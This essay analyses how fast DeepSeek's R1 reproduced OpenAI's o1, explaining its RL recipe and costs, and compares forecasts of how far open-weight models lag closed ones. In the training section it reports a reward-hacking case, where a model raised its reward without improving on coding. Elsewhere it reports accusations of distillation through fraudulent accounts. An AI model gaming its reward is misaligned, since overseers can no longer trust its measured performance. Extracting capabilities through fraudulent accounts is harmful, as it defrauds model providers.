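# Will future frontier AI results be reproduced as quickly as reasoning models were?

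## How reasoning models were reproduced, and what counts as reproduction

A reasoning model is a large language model trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. The American company OpenAI showed its first one, o1-preview, on 12 September 2024, but published neither the model nor the training method. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which anyone with enough hardware could download and run. R1 came close to OpenAI's finished o1 in mathematics and competitive programming.

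People have drawn large conclusions from that interval. If later advances at the frontier (the most capable models of their day) spread as fast, a great many people will be able to do what only one company could do months earlier, and governments will have only those months to prepare. If R1 was an unusually easy case, the leading developers may keep their advances to themselves for much longer. Which is more likely depends a good deal on what DeepSeek reproduced and what it already had when it began.

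A language model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights. Developers set most of them during pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text across trillions of tokens (words and word fragments). Pretraining produces a base model, which is knowledgeable but not yet much use as an assistant. Later stages shape how it responds. An open-weight model has finished parameters that anyone can download, even if its developer doesn't publish the data and code behind them. A closed model stays on its developer's servers, and outsiders can use it only through a product or programming interface, if at all. A reasoning trace is the text of a reasoning model's intermediate steps. Distillation means training one model on the outputs or judgements of another.

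### Three meanings of "reproduced"

When people say that DeepSeek reproduced o1, they may mean any of three things, and the evidence for each is different.

The weakest form of reproduction is a capability match, in which an open-weight model reaches the score that a closed model reached first. Its developer may have used the same method as the original, a different one, or distillation from the original's answers. Method reproduction is stronger and requires an outside group to publish a recipe that produces the same kind of gain, so that others can apply it to their own models. The recipe need not be the one the first developer used, and in the case of o1 nobody outside OpenAI can check whether it was. Full reproduction is the strictest sense and the closest to ordinary scientific usage. It requires public data, code and weights, so that anyone with enough compute could repeat the training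 from the beginning.

R1 matched the original model's capability on many tests and came with a method, but it was not a full reproduction. People who cite the case as a precedent tend to overlook this distinction, which matters because matching the capability, providing a method, and fully reproducing the result took very different lengths of time.

### From o1-preview to R1

Meyer (2025), in *Reliable ‘reasoning’ AI agents may be just around the corner*, traced the new kind of model back to o1 in September 2024. The o1-preview of that month was an early version. In November DeepSeek put a preview of its own reasoning model, R1-Lite, into its chat service, without letting anyone download it. OpenAI released the full o1 on 5 December. R1 followed on 20 January 2025, with its weights, a technical report and a licence that allows others to build on the model and to train on its outputs, as Interconnects'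 *DeepSeek R1's recipe to replicate o1 and the future of reasoning LMs* (2025) set out the next day. (Interconnects is a newsletter on how language models are trained, by a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, or Ai2.)

From o1-preview to R1 is 130 days. From the full o1 to R1 is 46. Both figures are correct, and they measure different things.

Strictly defined, lag is the time between a closed model first reaching a level of performance and an open-weight model reaching it. R1's scores are comparable to those of the full o1, so the lag is 46 days, counted from public release. But DeepSeek already had a working reasoning model in November, before the full o1 came out, so it did not reproduce o1 from scratch in those 46 days. The 130 days counted from September are a better guide to how long a capable rival needed once OpenAI had shown that such a model was possible, although DeepSeek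 was not starting from nothing then either. Both figures also leave out the time between OpenAI first getting the result internally and showing it publicly.

The figures below compare R1 with the 17 December 2024 version of o1. They come from the supplementary information to the later journal version of the R1 paper (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). DeepSeek took o1's scores from official reports because it had trouble accessing the o1 API from mainland China.

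| Test | o1 | R1 |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics), % solved | 79.2 | 79.8 |
| AIME 2025, problems solved out of 15 | 12.0 | 11.3 |
| Codeforces (programming contests), rating | 2,061 | 2,029 |
| SWE-bench Verified (repairs to real software), % | 48.9 | 49.2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), % | 75.7 | 71.5 |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code), % | 61.7 | 53.3 |
| SimpleQA (recall of obscure facts), % | 47.0 | 30.1 |

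AIME is the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for school students whose answers are all whole numbers. The 2025 exam is the more trustworthy of the two because the organisers set it after R1's training, so its problems could not have leaked into the data. R1 trails o1 slightly on that exam. Overall, R1 closely matches o1 on contest mathematics and programming but scores 17 points lower on factual recall. This is about what one would expect if DeepSeek had reproduced the new training stage that made o1 distinctive but started from a weaker base model.

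Several groups were converging on the same result as R1. QwQ-32B-Preview, an earlier open-weight attempt from the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 50.0 on AIME 2024 when DeepSeek tested it. Another reasoning model, Kimi 1.5, was released on the same day as R1.

### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek began with its own base model, V3-Base, which has 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for any given token. Guo, Yang and colleagues describe what came next in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the peer-reviewed account that Nature published in September 2025.

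They first made an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly to the base model. Reinforcement learning (RL) has a model attempt tasks and makes the behavior that earns a reward more likely. The rewards were verifiable, meaning that a program decided them rather than a person. For a mathematics problem, the program compared the final answer with the known one. For a programming problem, it ran the code against test cases. A second, minor rule rewarded the model for putting its reasoning and its answer between the right markers. They gave the model no examples of good reasoning, and the program did not evaluate the reasoning itself.

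Turning such rewards into changes in the weights is the job of an algorithm named Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. For each question the model writes a group of G answers; DeepSeek used 16. The program gives each answer i a reward r_i, and GRPO computes how much better or worse that answer did than its siblings. This quantity is the answer's advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_G)) / std(r_1, …, r_G)

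Ignoring the formatting reward, suppose that 4 of the 16 answers are right and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75), or about 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.25 / 0.43, or about −0.58. Training makes the tokens of the right answers more probable and those of the wrong answers less probable, in proportion to these advantages. If only one of the 16 answers is right, its advantage rises to about +3.87, so training reinforces it more strongly. If all the answers are right or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question.

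The full objective adds two brakes. Write ρ_i for the probability that the updated model gives to answer i, divided by the probability that the old model gave it. For each question, GRPO maximises the average over the group of

min(ρ_i A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1−ε, 1+ε) A_i) − β D_KL

The clipping removes any further gain from pushing an answer's probability outside a band around its old value. The last term, weighted by a small constant β, penalises the model for drifting from a reference copy of itself. DeepSeek replaced this copy with a newer one every 400 steps. GRPO saves memory and computation by omitting the separate value model that PPO, an older and more common algorithm, uses to estimate advantages. That value model is typically about as large as the model being trained.

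R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps of 32 questions each. Its answers grew longer during training and began to include passages where the model checked its work and tried another approach.

R1-Zero was hard to read, though, and drifted between English and Chinese in mid-thought. To get a usable product DeepSeek went back to the base model and trained it in four stages, which the January preprint, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), already laid out:

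1. Fine-tuning on a few thousand readable reasoning traces, written by R1-Zero and cleaned up by other models and human annotators.
2. RL on checkable problems, as before, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.
3. Another round of fine-tuning, on about 800,000 examples. Some 600,000 were reasoning problems for which DeepSeek had sampled several answers and kept the correct ones; the rest covered writing, factual questions and the like.
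4. A last round of RL that mixed checkable problems with general requests, where a model trained on preference data supplied the reward.

DeepSeek also made small reasoning models with very little extra compute. It fine-tuned six open models from the Qwen and Meta's Llama families, with between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters, on those same 800,000 examples, without RL. The 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while a Qwen base model of the same size scored 47.0% after more than 10,000 steps of RL instead. So once a strong reasoning model exists and its traces are available, training on those traces works better than repeating the RL, at least for small models, and takes much less compute.

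### What the $294,000 bought

The most quoted number is the training cost, $294,000, which assumes a rent of $2 per chip-hour. According to the DeepSeek-AI supplement, training took 147,000 chip-hours on Nvidia H800s: 101,000 for R1-Zero, 5,000 to generate fine-tuning data and 41,000 for R1. R1-Zero took about eight days on 512 chips, and R1 took about four more.

The sum leaves out the base model, V3. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues cite a cost of $5.576 million for V3, 19 times that of the reasoning stage. DeepSeek calculated both figures from chip-hours at market rates. The sum also leaves out pilot runs on a 30-billion-parameter model, failed approaches, salaries, and the purchase of the chips. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025) stated under its headline that a start-up had made the model for $300,000, but later correctly added that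 sum to the roughly $6 million for the base model.

Still, the small number is the right estimate of what it cost to turn a good base model into a reasoning model, for someone who knew how. In early 2025 that was about $300,000 for a very large model. V3 was open-weight, so from December 2024 anyone could use it without spending the $5.6 million to train it. Outsiders lacked the recipe and the data, and DeepSeek published only the recipe.

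### Open-R1 and the missing pieces

Within days, Hugging Face, which hosts most of the world's open-weight models, set out to supply the training data and training code that had not been released with R1's open weights. *Open-R1* (2025), the company's post launching the project, laid out three steps. The first was to replicate the small distilled models by collecting reasoning traces from R1. The second was to replicate the pure RL that had produced R1-Zero, which would require assembling large new sets of mathematics, logic and programming problems. The third was to show the whole path from a base model through several stages to a finished reasoning model. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company meant to replicate R1 in "just a few weeks", with a cluster of 768 Nvidia H100 chips.

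Hugging Face's *Open-R1* update (2025), published a week into the project, gave scores for the six distilled models on a standard mathematics test, all within about three points of what DeepSeek had reported. This confirms the evaluation of the finished weights but does not yet test the training. The team had also added GRPO to Hugging Face's free training library. Generating traces proved harder than expected. R1's answers averaged 6,000 tokens, and two servers of eight H100s each could hold only eight requests at once, so the engineers moved to four servers.

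Hugging Face declared the first step complete in May 2025, with a public set of about 350,000 verified traces from R1 and a recipe for a 7-billion-parameter model that performs like DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size. That was four months after R1 came out, roughly the same as the gap between o1-preview and R1. Hugging Face does not appear to have since announced that the second or third step is finished. The project's page, Hugging Face's *Open R1*, still described it as "a work in progress" in a copy from May 2026.

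It would be unfair to read this as a failure of the method. Other groups reproduced the central effect almost at once, on a small scale. The same Hugging Face post lists TinyZero, which showed a 3-billion-parameter model learning to check its own work for less than $30 of computing, and a group at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology that saw reasoning emerge in a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model. By September 2025 Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who had reviewed the Nature paper, could tell Scientific American that replication attempts by other laboratories made the recipe look good enough to work without any copying from OpenAI's models. (Whether DeepSeek did copy is a separate dispute, and the company denies it.)

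Most of the small replications started from open-weight base models whose pretraining data nobody outside the developer has seen. If that data included the test questions, or something very like them, RL may only be drawing out answers the base model had already memorized. Researchers have found cases in which rewarding a model at random helped about as much as rewarding it for correct answers. Ruling out memorization requires seeing all of the training data, back to the first stage of pretraining.

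### A fully open reasoning model

In December 2025 Ai2, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, released a family of models together with their pretraining text, the fine-tuning and RL data, the code for every stage, the intermediate checkpoints and the training logs (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025, *Olmo 3*). The strongest model, Olmo 3.1 Think, has 32 billion parameters and scored 80.6% on AIME 2024 and 78.1% on AIME 2025 in Ai2's tests. Its AIME 2024 score is level with those of R1 and o1.

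Full reproduction also arrived, a year after the full o1 and 15 months after o1-preview, but across a narrower range of tasks. Olmo 3.1 Think scored 57.5% on graduate-level science questions, where DeepSeek's comparison listed R1 at 71.5% and o1 at 75.7%. The two laboratories tested under different conditions, so the exact gap is unreliable, but those conditions alone don't explain a difference of 14 points or more. In Ai2's own tests, Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model of the same size, scored higher than Olmo on science, with 67.3%, and lower on AIME 2025, with 70.9%. Ai2 called its model the strongest fully open reasoning model so far, but did not claim that it led open-weight models.

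Ettinger and colleagues report that 56 days passed between the start of training and the evaluation of the first 32-billion-parameter Think model. They used a cluster of 1,024 H100s, which comes to $2.75 million at $2 per chip-hour. About 47 of those days went to the base model and nine to everything after it. (Olmo 3.1 Think had further RL after that.) The team adds that it had already settled on a recipe, and that research into new ideas could have made the schedule considerably longer. As with DeepSeek, most of the money went into the base model, and turning it into a reasoning model cost comparatively little.

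The release also includes models that Ai2 trained with RL directly from its 7-billion-parameter base model, using questions screened against the pretraining data. This is essentially the experiment that Open-R1 had planned as its second step, at a fraction of the size of R1-Zero. But Ai2 was building on existing work. Its fine-tuning data for the Think models includes reasoning traces written by language models, and by 2025 many open reasoning models were available to write them. The day after R1 came out, Interconnects had predicted that the easiest way for a newcomer to get starting data would be to generate it with R1. Ai2's year is therefore the time a full reproduction took when an open capability match already existed, and how long it would have taken without one is unknown.

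### Why this case was quick

Five conditions worked in DeepSeek's favour, and a later result need not meet any of them.

DeepSeek already had a strong base model, which mattered more than the simplicity of the final method suggests. The DeepSeek-AI supplement reports that the team first tried RL on models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, but they fell into repetition as their answers lengthened and did not improve on AIME. Gains came only with base models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters. This is partly because GRPO needs some correct answers to reinforce. A base model that solves 15.6% of problems will get two or three answers right in a group of 16, while one that solves almost none will produce many groups with no correct answers. TinyZero avoided this difficulty by giving its small model much easier puzzles. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, the same month as the full o1, so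 it had finished the slow and expensive part of the work before anyone had a finished OpenAI model to compare with.

The added stage was cheap, and a full run took eight days on 512 chips, so a team could make a few failed attempts and still finish within a few months. DeepSeek did have a few failed attempts. A method that costs tens of millions of dollars per trial would leave far less room for mistakes, however good the engineers.

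DeepSeek kept to problems with a definite result, so programs could check the answers. It left out mathematical proofs because it could not easily tell whether a proof was correct. Where it had to use a trained model to score answers, it ran into a known problem. In one run the reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell, because the model had learned to produce answers that scored well without being better. Guo and colleagues concede that this kind of RL remains an open problem for tasks without a reliable checker, such as writing. They also did little of it on software engineering, where each check takes so long that it slows the whole training run, and R1 improved little on V3 there. Contest mathematics is close to ideal for this method because answers are short, checking is instant, and people have been recording problems with their solutions for a very long time.

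The method was simple enough for others to find without a paper. OpenAI had published no recipe, and many outsiders supposed that o1 relied on an elaborate search over possible lines of thought. DeepSeek tried search, as well as models that grade each step of the reasoning, and gave up on both. A simpler method worked. The exact algorithm was not critical either, since in DeepSeek's own comparison on a smaller model, the older PPO came close to GRPO after careful tuning. After R1's release, Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said DeepSeek had found ideas similar to those behind o1. Interconnects concluded that new technical recipes "normally aren't moats", since a proof of concept or a leak usually gets the knowledge out. That conclusion fits this case, but it is less certain to hold when an advance depends on many small pieces of engineering and no single idea would reveal it.

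The reproduction also depended on DeepSeek's willingness to release its model, a condition that is easy to overlook because it isn't technical. In November 2024 DeepSeek ran its reasoning model only on its own servers, so the public could do no more with it than with o1-preview. By January the company had improved the model and decided to give it away under a permissive licence, with a description of how to make another. If it hadn't, the company would have had the same knowledge, but the lag to an open-weight match would have kept growing until another developer chose to publish.

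## Three views of how fast the next results will spread

People who follow the field closely disagree about what R1 means for future results. Some expect open-weight models to stay a few months behind the closed frontier, or to catch up with it. Others expect the leaders to extend their lead as chips, data and unpublished know-how accumulate in a few companies. A third view is that the answer depends on the skill, because some skills are much easier to copy than others. Several of the writers below make arguments that support more than one of these views.

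### Followers will stay close

The boldest version comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling (2022 to 2024), reasoning (2024 to 2025) and the present agentic era, in which models carry out long tasks with tools such as a code editor or a web browser. For each era, they chose the benchmarks that people cared about then, set the best result to 100, scaled the other models' results against it and averaged the scores. They then looked for the first open-weight model to match the closed model that had started the era.

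| Era | Closed model | Open-weight model that matched it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B | about 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1-preview | R1-0528, an update of R1 | 8.5 months |
| Agentic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6 | 4.8 months |
| Agentic | GPT-5.2 | GLM-5.2 | 6 months |

(The first figure runs from GPT-3.5 Turbo's launch in March 2023 to July 2024.) Cloutier and colleagues conclude that the time needed to catch up halves with each era. They describe a cycle in which a leading laboratory finishes promising research and jumps ahead, and the others then work out which advances mattered and build them into their own models. They write that "nothing stays secret forever", especially when followers can train on the leader's outputs.

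The halving is based on three eras and depends on measuring the last one from Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the firm's own tests, and if the last era is measured from GPT-5.2 instead, the time fell by less than a third. The reasoning row also depends heavily on the choice of test. R1 kept up with o1 on contest mathematics, but on SemiAnalysis's broader set, which included very hard expert questions, the original R1 fell 12.1 points short, and o1 was not matched until May 2025. Still, all the later times are shorter than the first, and the initial shortfall also shrank, from 35.8 points in the first era to 12.1 in the second.

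One objection is that closed models now undergo longer safety testing before release, which makes less-tested open rivals appear closer than they are. Cloutier and colleagues answer that long delays also occurred in the past. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, while they put the wait between the training of Anthropic's Mythos model and the release of its sibling Fable at no more than 114 days. This defends the trend in the gap, but the gap itself could still be larger than release dates suggest. If Opus 4.5 had also waited 114 days, the true lag behind it would have been about eight and a half months.

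*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, suggests that followers can be quick because they know a result is possible and can work towards it without fearing a dead end. One of its examples is the four-minute mile, which other runners soon broke once Roger Bannister had done it. The other is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release, despite having limited public information.

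Followers can also save money by learning from one another. Nathan Lambert, the researcher who writes Interconnects, points out in *How open model ecosystems compound* (2026) that most of the compute behind a leading model goes into research and development rather than the final training run. China's leading developers all publish, so each can skip experiments that another has already run. He thinks this could let them keep building models for longer than outsiders expect.

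Commercial demand also encourages reproduction. The chief executive of the software company Kong told Axios that use of open-weight models had surged because flagship closed models were "too expensive" (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026). Business Standard (2026) reported a finding by Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, that the price of GPT-4-level performance had fallen from about $20 to $0.40 per million tokens in three years, largely because of open models. But these are prices for using an old capability, and they don't measure what it costs a developer to match a new one.

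Mozilla went further in July 2026, declaring that open models were "no longer playing catch-up" and that the performance gap was just 3%. The underlying report supports a weaker claim. According to the Civic Tech Field Guide, the gap had recently widened from zero to 3.3%. Mozilla has long campaigned for open software, and its headline is best taken as evidence that the average gap was small in mid-2026.

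Stronger evidence came the same month, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. A commentator at Brookings, the Washington research institute, observed that K3 was so close to the best American models that distillation alone could hardly explain its performance. Talent and resources must explain much of the rest. If that is right, cutting off access to closed models' outputs would slow the followers but not stop them.

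### The leaders will pull away

Pessimists about open models start with the gap in compute. Epoch AI notes that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch considers three ways cleverness might make up for a tenfold shortage.

A poorer laboratory could try to keep up by inventing better methods. But testing ideas also takes compute, and some inventions help more at larger scale, which favours laboratories that are already large. The rich companies also pay early-career researchers about twice what DeepSeek does. A poorer laboratory could instead copy the leaders' methods, helped by the four-minute-mile effect. However, the leaders can learn from the follower too, particularly if it publishes its work. And even a follower that understood a new method on the day of release would need perhaps three months to train a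 model with it, while the leaders moved on. The third option is to train on the leaders' outputs, which Epoch considers the most effective of the three, perhaps giving a several-fold saving.

A method narrows the leader's advantage in effective compute only if it improves the follower's efficiency more than the leader's. Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the efficiency of the methods that use it. If the leader has ten times the follower's computation and distillation makes the follower three times as efficient, the leader's advantage drops from 10 times to about 3.3 times. If a new method makes both of them three times as efficient, the advantage stays at 10 times.

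A simple model turns that ratio into time. Suppose that capability depends on effective compute alone, and that everyone's effective compute grows by the same factor G each year. If the leader has R times as much as the follower, the follower reaches the leader's present level after

L = log R / log G

years. With R = 10 and, for illustration, G = 10, the lag is one year. With R = 3.3 it is about six months. The lag stays constant as long as the ratio does, however large the absolute sums become, and it lengthens if the leaders buy chips faster than the followers or if distillation stops working.

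This fits Epoch's reading of the record. Epoch guesses that open and Chinese models have not fallen far behind because the compute gap has not changed much. It thinks the US–China gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years and may grow, since American companies are building data centres on a vast scale while export controls restrict China's supply of chips. Leading companies can also run more copies of the best models for their own research, which might widen the capability gap even if the ratio of compute stays the same. Epoch says it bases all this on limited evidence and can't rule out a breakthrough that overturns it. But Tang Jie, the head of Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, has also said that the gap may actually be widening.

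In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), Lambert calls it surprising that the best closed models had not increased their lead over open ones, given how much more their makers spend on training and research. Anyone who expects compute to determine how quickly results spread has to explain why this extra spending had not yet widened the gap.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using fraudulent accounts to extract Claude's abilities. It argued that the apparently rapid progress of these laboratories depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. On this account, they would be further behind without distillation, and because distillation on such a scale needs advanced chips, restricting chips would limit both ordinary training and distillation. In July Anthropic's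 chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company did not want to ban open weights, but did want to keep powerful chips from authoritarian governments, stop industrial-scale distillation and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models.

This implies that the lag would lengthen if the controls worked, though it is not quite a forecast. Anthropic sells closed models, so it would benefit if the controls worked. The company counted the exchanges it attributed to each rival. The counts show how hard the rivals tried, but not how much worse their models would have been without Claude.

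In May 2026, Amodei estimated that China was still six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, as Axios pointed out, Moonshot had a model that rivalled Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 on key benchmarks. General benchmarks don't measure cyber skill, so this doesn't refute his estimate. When the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested an open-weight Chinese model from June on cyber tasks, it found a lag of four to seven months, which overlaps the low end of Amodei's range.

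By November the reporting had shifted in the pessimists' favour. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* described tighter American rules on renting chips to Chinese companies through other Asian countries, a reported delay to Zhipu's releases, and closed-model developers hiding more of their models' reasoning from would-be distillers. In September Mozilla had estimated that open-weight models were three to six months behind. Tom's Hardware suggested that the lag of Chinese models could grow to nine months if curbs on distillation hold Chinese development back further, but it gave no calculation for that figure. The scenario is plausible, since the chip rules and guarded outputs are real, but nobody had yet measured a nine-month lag.

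### Some results will spread and others won't

Lambert partly agrees with both sides. He was working on Ai2's open Olmo models when he wrote *Open models in perpetual catch-up* (2026), and he counts himself among the biggest advocates of open models, so his pessimism about their reaching the frontier runs against his interests. In February he thought the gap between open models and the frontier was holding steady at about six months, and that a lag of six to nine months was by far the most likely future. Each time new releases prompted claims that open models had never been closer, he thought the claims were overblown.

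But that steady average covers very different skills. Lambert expects open models to stay close in coding, where public code is plentiful and a program can often check the result. As with R1's contest mathematics, a developer with a reliable checker can generate its own training signal and doesn't need the leader's data.

Lambert expects the closed companies to keep their advantage in what he calls robustness, meaning how well a model handles the new kinds of problem a user keeps bringing it. Models with similar benchmark scores can differ considerably in robustness. The best training material for it may be the work people do every day in products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A company that sees users accept, correct or abandon a model's work could apply reinforcement learning directly to that feedback. Lambert called this the first clear technical area in which closed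 laboratories can dominate, writing in Interconnects. An open-weight developer sees much less of what users do with its models when they run on other people's machines.

He also thinks reinforcement learning makes distillation, the followers' favourite shortcut, less useful, because a stronger model's answers only partly substitute for a model's own attempts at a task. So he expects distillation to matter less over time, and doesn't think restricting it would decide the contest. He disagrees with Anthropic on this.

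As a result, open models would take over repetitive jobs in business software, where a company can test one model on one task and then leave it running. People whose work changes from hour to hour would still use closed models as assistants.

Several findings from 2026 are consistent with this view. According to UC Today's *Mozilla Report*, the study behind the 3% headline also found open models level with closed ones on coding, following instructions and general knowledge. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, which tests long tasks at a computer's command line, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% and the best open model 67.9%. Kimi K3 outscored Claude Fable 5 on Cloutier and colleagues' composite, but they concede that they still prefer Fable for their daily work. NeuronFeed reports that Fable 5 led K3 by 92 Elo points in a comparison of professional tasks graded by experts, which on the usual Elo scale means winning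 about 63 of every 100 head-to-head comparisons. The lag also differs by subject. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists it as about four months overall but about seven for visual and spatial reasoning.

The line between skills that spread quickly and skills that don't is not sharp. A program also checks the results on Terminal-Bench, so a checker alone does not guarantee a quick match. Models need realistic environments to practise long tasks, and each attempt takes longer. Still, open models matched the first agentic models on SemiAnalysis's tests within about half a year, so agentic work is within their reach too. Much of the remaining disagreement is about whether those tests reflect the real work. Cloutier and colleagues warn that developers can raise a public score by building practice tasks that closely resemble the benchmark.

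Lambert's view also has a weakness. If the closed models' lasting advantage lies in qualities that are hard to measure, no open model's score can show that the advantage has gone. The preferences of paying users are probably the best evidence, but they also reflect the quality of the surrounding product. Lambert does make one testable prediction, that Chinese open-weight developers would run into funding trouble as soon as late 2026, with effects on their models three to nine months later. In September, after Kimi K3, Lambert's *Open-Source AI & Open Models Reading List* (2026) still summarised the February essay as explaining why open models would constantly be behind.

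### The lag that was due to reach zero

*A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026) gives an exact date for open-weight models catching up with closed ones. Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, made the forecast in about June 2026 and jokingly advised readers to cash in their pensions and spend the remaining six months on a remote island. He had extended a chart circulating on Twitter, which used the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models and combines the results into one score. For each month, the chart showed how much earlier a closed model had first reached that month's best open-weight score. This lag had been shrinking since about the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the points reached zero around 3 December 2026.

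He was joking, and explained why. Artificial Analysis publishes 18 benchmarks, and when he repeated the exercise on all of them, the average lag was just under five months and had stayed almost completely flat. The lag in coding had fallen from 15 months to one or two, but on most of the other tests it had grown moderately. The same data could therefore be used to predict parity by Christmas or no progress at all.

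Open-weight models were still far from parity as the date approached. In November, Tom's Hardware reported index scores of 65 for Claude Fable 5.2 and 47 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model. Artificial Analysis had changed the tests in its index by then. Interconnects was discussing version 5 at the end of October, and Chinese models did somewhat worse on the added benchmarks. Dborin's line was based on scores from an older version, so the November scores can't be compared with it exactly, but an 18-point gap made parity by the predicted date very unlikely.

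The line would have been a poor guide even if the index hadn't changed, because it started near a peak. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by yaroslavvb, used the same index and found that the lag peaked at 9.8 months with DeepSeek V3 in December 2024. Any line drawn from a peak will slope down for a while. The lag had fallen to 2.2 months with DeepSeek V4 Pro but was back up to 3.4 with GLM-5.2 by about the time Dborin wrote. A line from ten months in December 2024 to zero in December 2026 would also put open models two and a half months ahead by the middle of 2027.

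Copying alone will never bring the lag to zero. A follower can understand a result and prepare its data faster, but it still has to train a model, which takes about three months by Epoch's rough figure. To draw level, an open developer would have to find something first, or the leaders would have to stall. Training time is also an obstacle to SemiAnalysis's halving, since another halving would take the lag from 4.8 months to 2.4, which is shorter than a training run.

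A subtler problem is that Dborin's chart plots what scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calls the backward-looking gap. This is how long ago the frontier stood where the follower stands today. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach today's frontier. Suppose the best open model scores 50 in June and a closed model first scored 50 in January. The backward-looking gap is five months whether the best closed model in June scores 51 or 80, although 80 is far harder for the follower to reach. Because progress arrives in separate releases, the measured lag also grows by a month every month until a new open model appears, then drops at once. With so few releases, a delay of a few weeks at one or two companies can change the slope of the whole trend line.

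### Where the views part

A trend line can't settle the matter, then, and the disagreement comes down to five questions about how followers keep up.

- **Cost:** A follower's chances depend on whether the next step is anywhere near as cheap as adding reasoning to a good base model was.
- **Environments:** If new skills come from practice in simulated workplaces that the leading companies build or buy for themselves, knowing the training algorithm won't be enough to reproduce them.
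- **Distillation:** Training on closed models' outputs has shortened the lag by an unknown amount, and it matters a great deal whether followers could keep pace without it.
- **Secrecy:** A company that keeps a result to itself gives followers neither the proof that it is possible nor a model to learn from.
- **Means and motives:** The open-weight lag ends only when some developer has the chips and money to match a result and still wants to give the model away.

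## How far open models have trailed since 2025

All five questions concern how far open models lag, and figures for models released in 2026 range from about two months to about eight. Some of that spread reflects real differences between skills. The rest comes from how people measure the lag, so this section covers the arithmetic first.

### Computing a lag

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses the simplest method. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language models, measured the gap on 3 December 2026 using Artificial Analysis' Progress Index. According to the company's *AI Trends*, the index is an estimate based on item response theory, a technique from educational testing. It infers the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together, so models that took different tests can be placed on one scale. Raschka preferred it to the company's better-known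 Intelligence Index because the tests in that index change from version to version.

For each major open-weight release, he counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as high to when the weights became public. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, for example, scored 337, and its weights came out on 4 November 2026. The first closed model at that level was Claude Fable 5.1, from 1 September, so Kimi was 64 days behind. Kimi was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so by then the lag had grown to 93 days, although neither model had changed.

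In symbols, let F(t) be the best closed score available on date t and O(t) the best open-weight score. The lag is

L(t) = t − s, where s is the first date on which F(s) ≥ O(t).

Measuring the lag only on release days records it at its lowest points. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out in July, and K3.1 Pro followed about 100 days later. If no better open model had appeared in between, the lag would have climbed from 95 days to about 195 before K3.1 Pro cut it to 64. The average over those months would have been about 145 days, roughly 50% more than the release-day figure. The release-day figure is the better guide to how fast a developer can follow, while the daily average is closer to what someone who relies on open models experiences.

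Even a model's release date can be disputed. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American governments' AI testing institutes, gives 16 July as Kimi K3's release date and 27 July as the planned date for publishing its weights, which left the model closed for the eleven days in between.

How far open models trail also depends on their country of origin. The best American open model in December, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323. Claude Fable 5 had reached that level 175 days before Amazon released Ergo's weights on 1 December, which puts the best American open model about three months behind the best Chinese one.

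### Why points don't convert into months

The gap in score on a given day is a plain subtraction:

G(t) = F(t) − O(t)

On 3 December the leading closed model was Claude Fable 5.2, with 368 points, so the gap was 31 points. A new closed model immediately widens the gap without changing the lag, while a month without releases lengthens the lag without changing the gap.

The best-known figures come from Epoch AI, whose Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Between 1 January and 28 May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months and eight points behind the closed frontier. The closed frontier rises by about one point a month, half the rate implied by dividing eight points by four months. Epoch compares eight points to the distance from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

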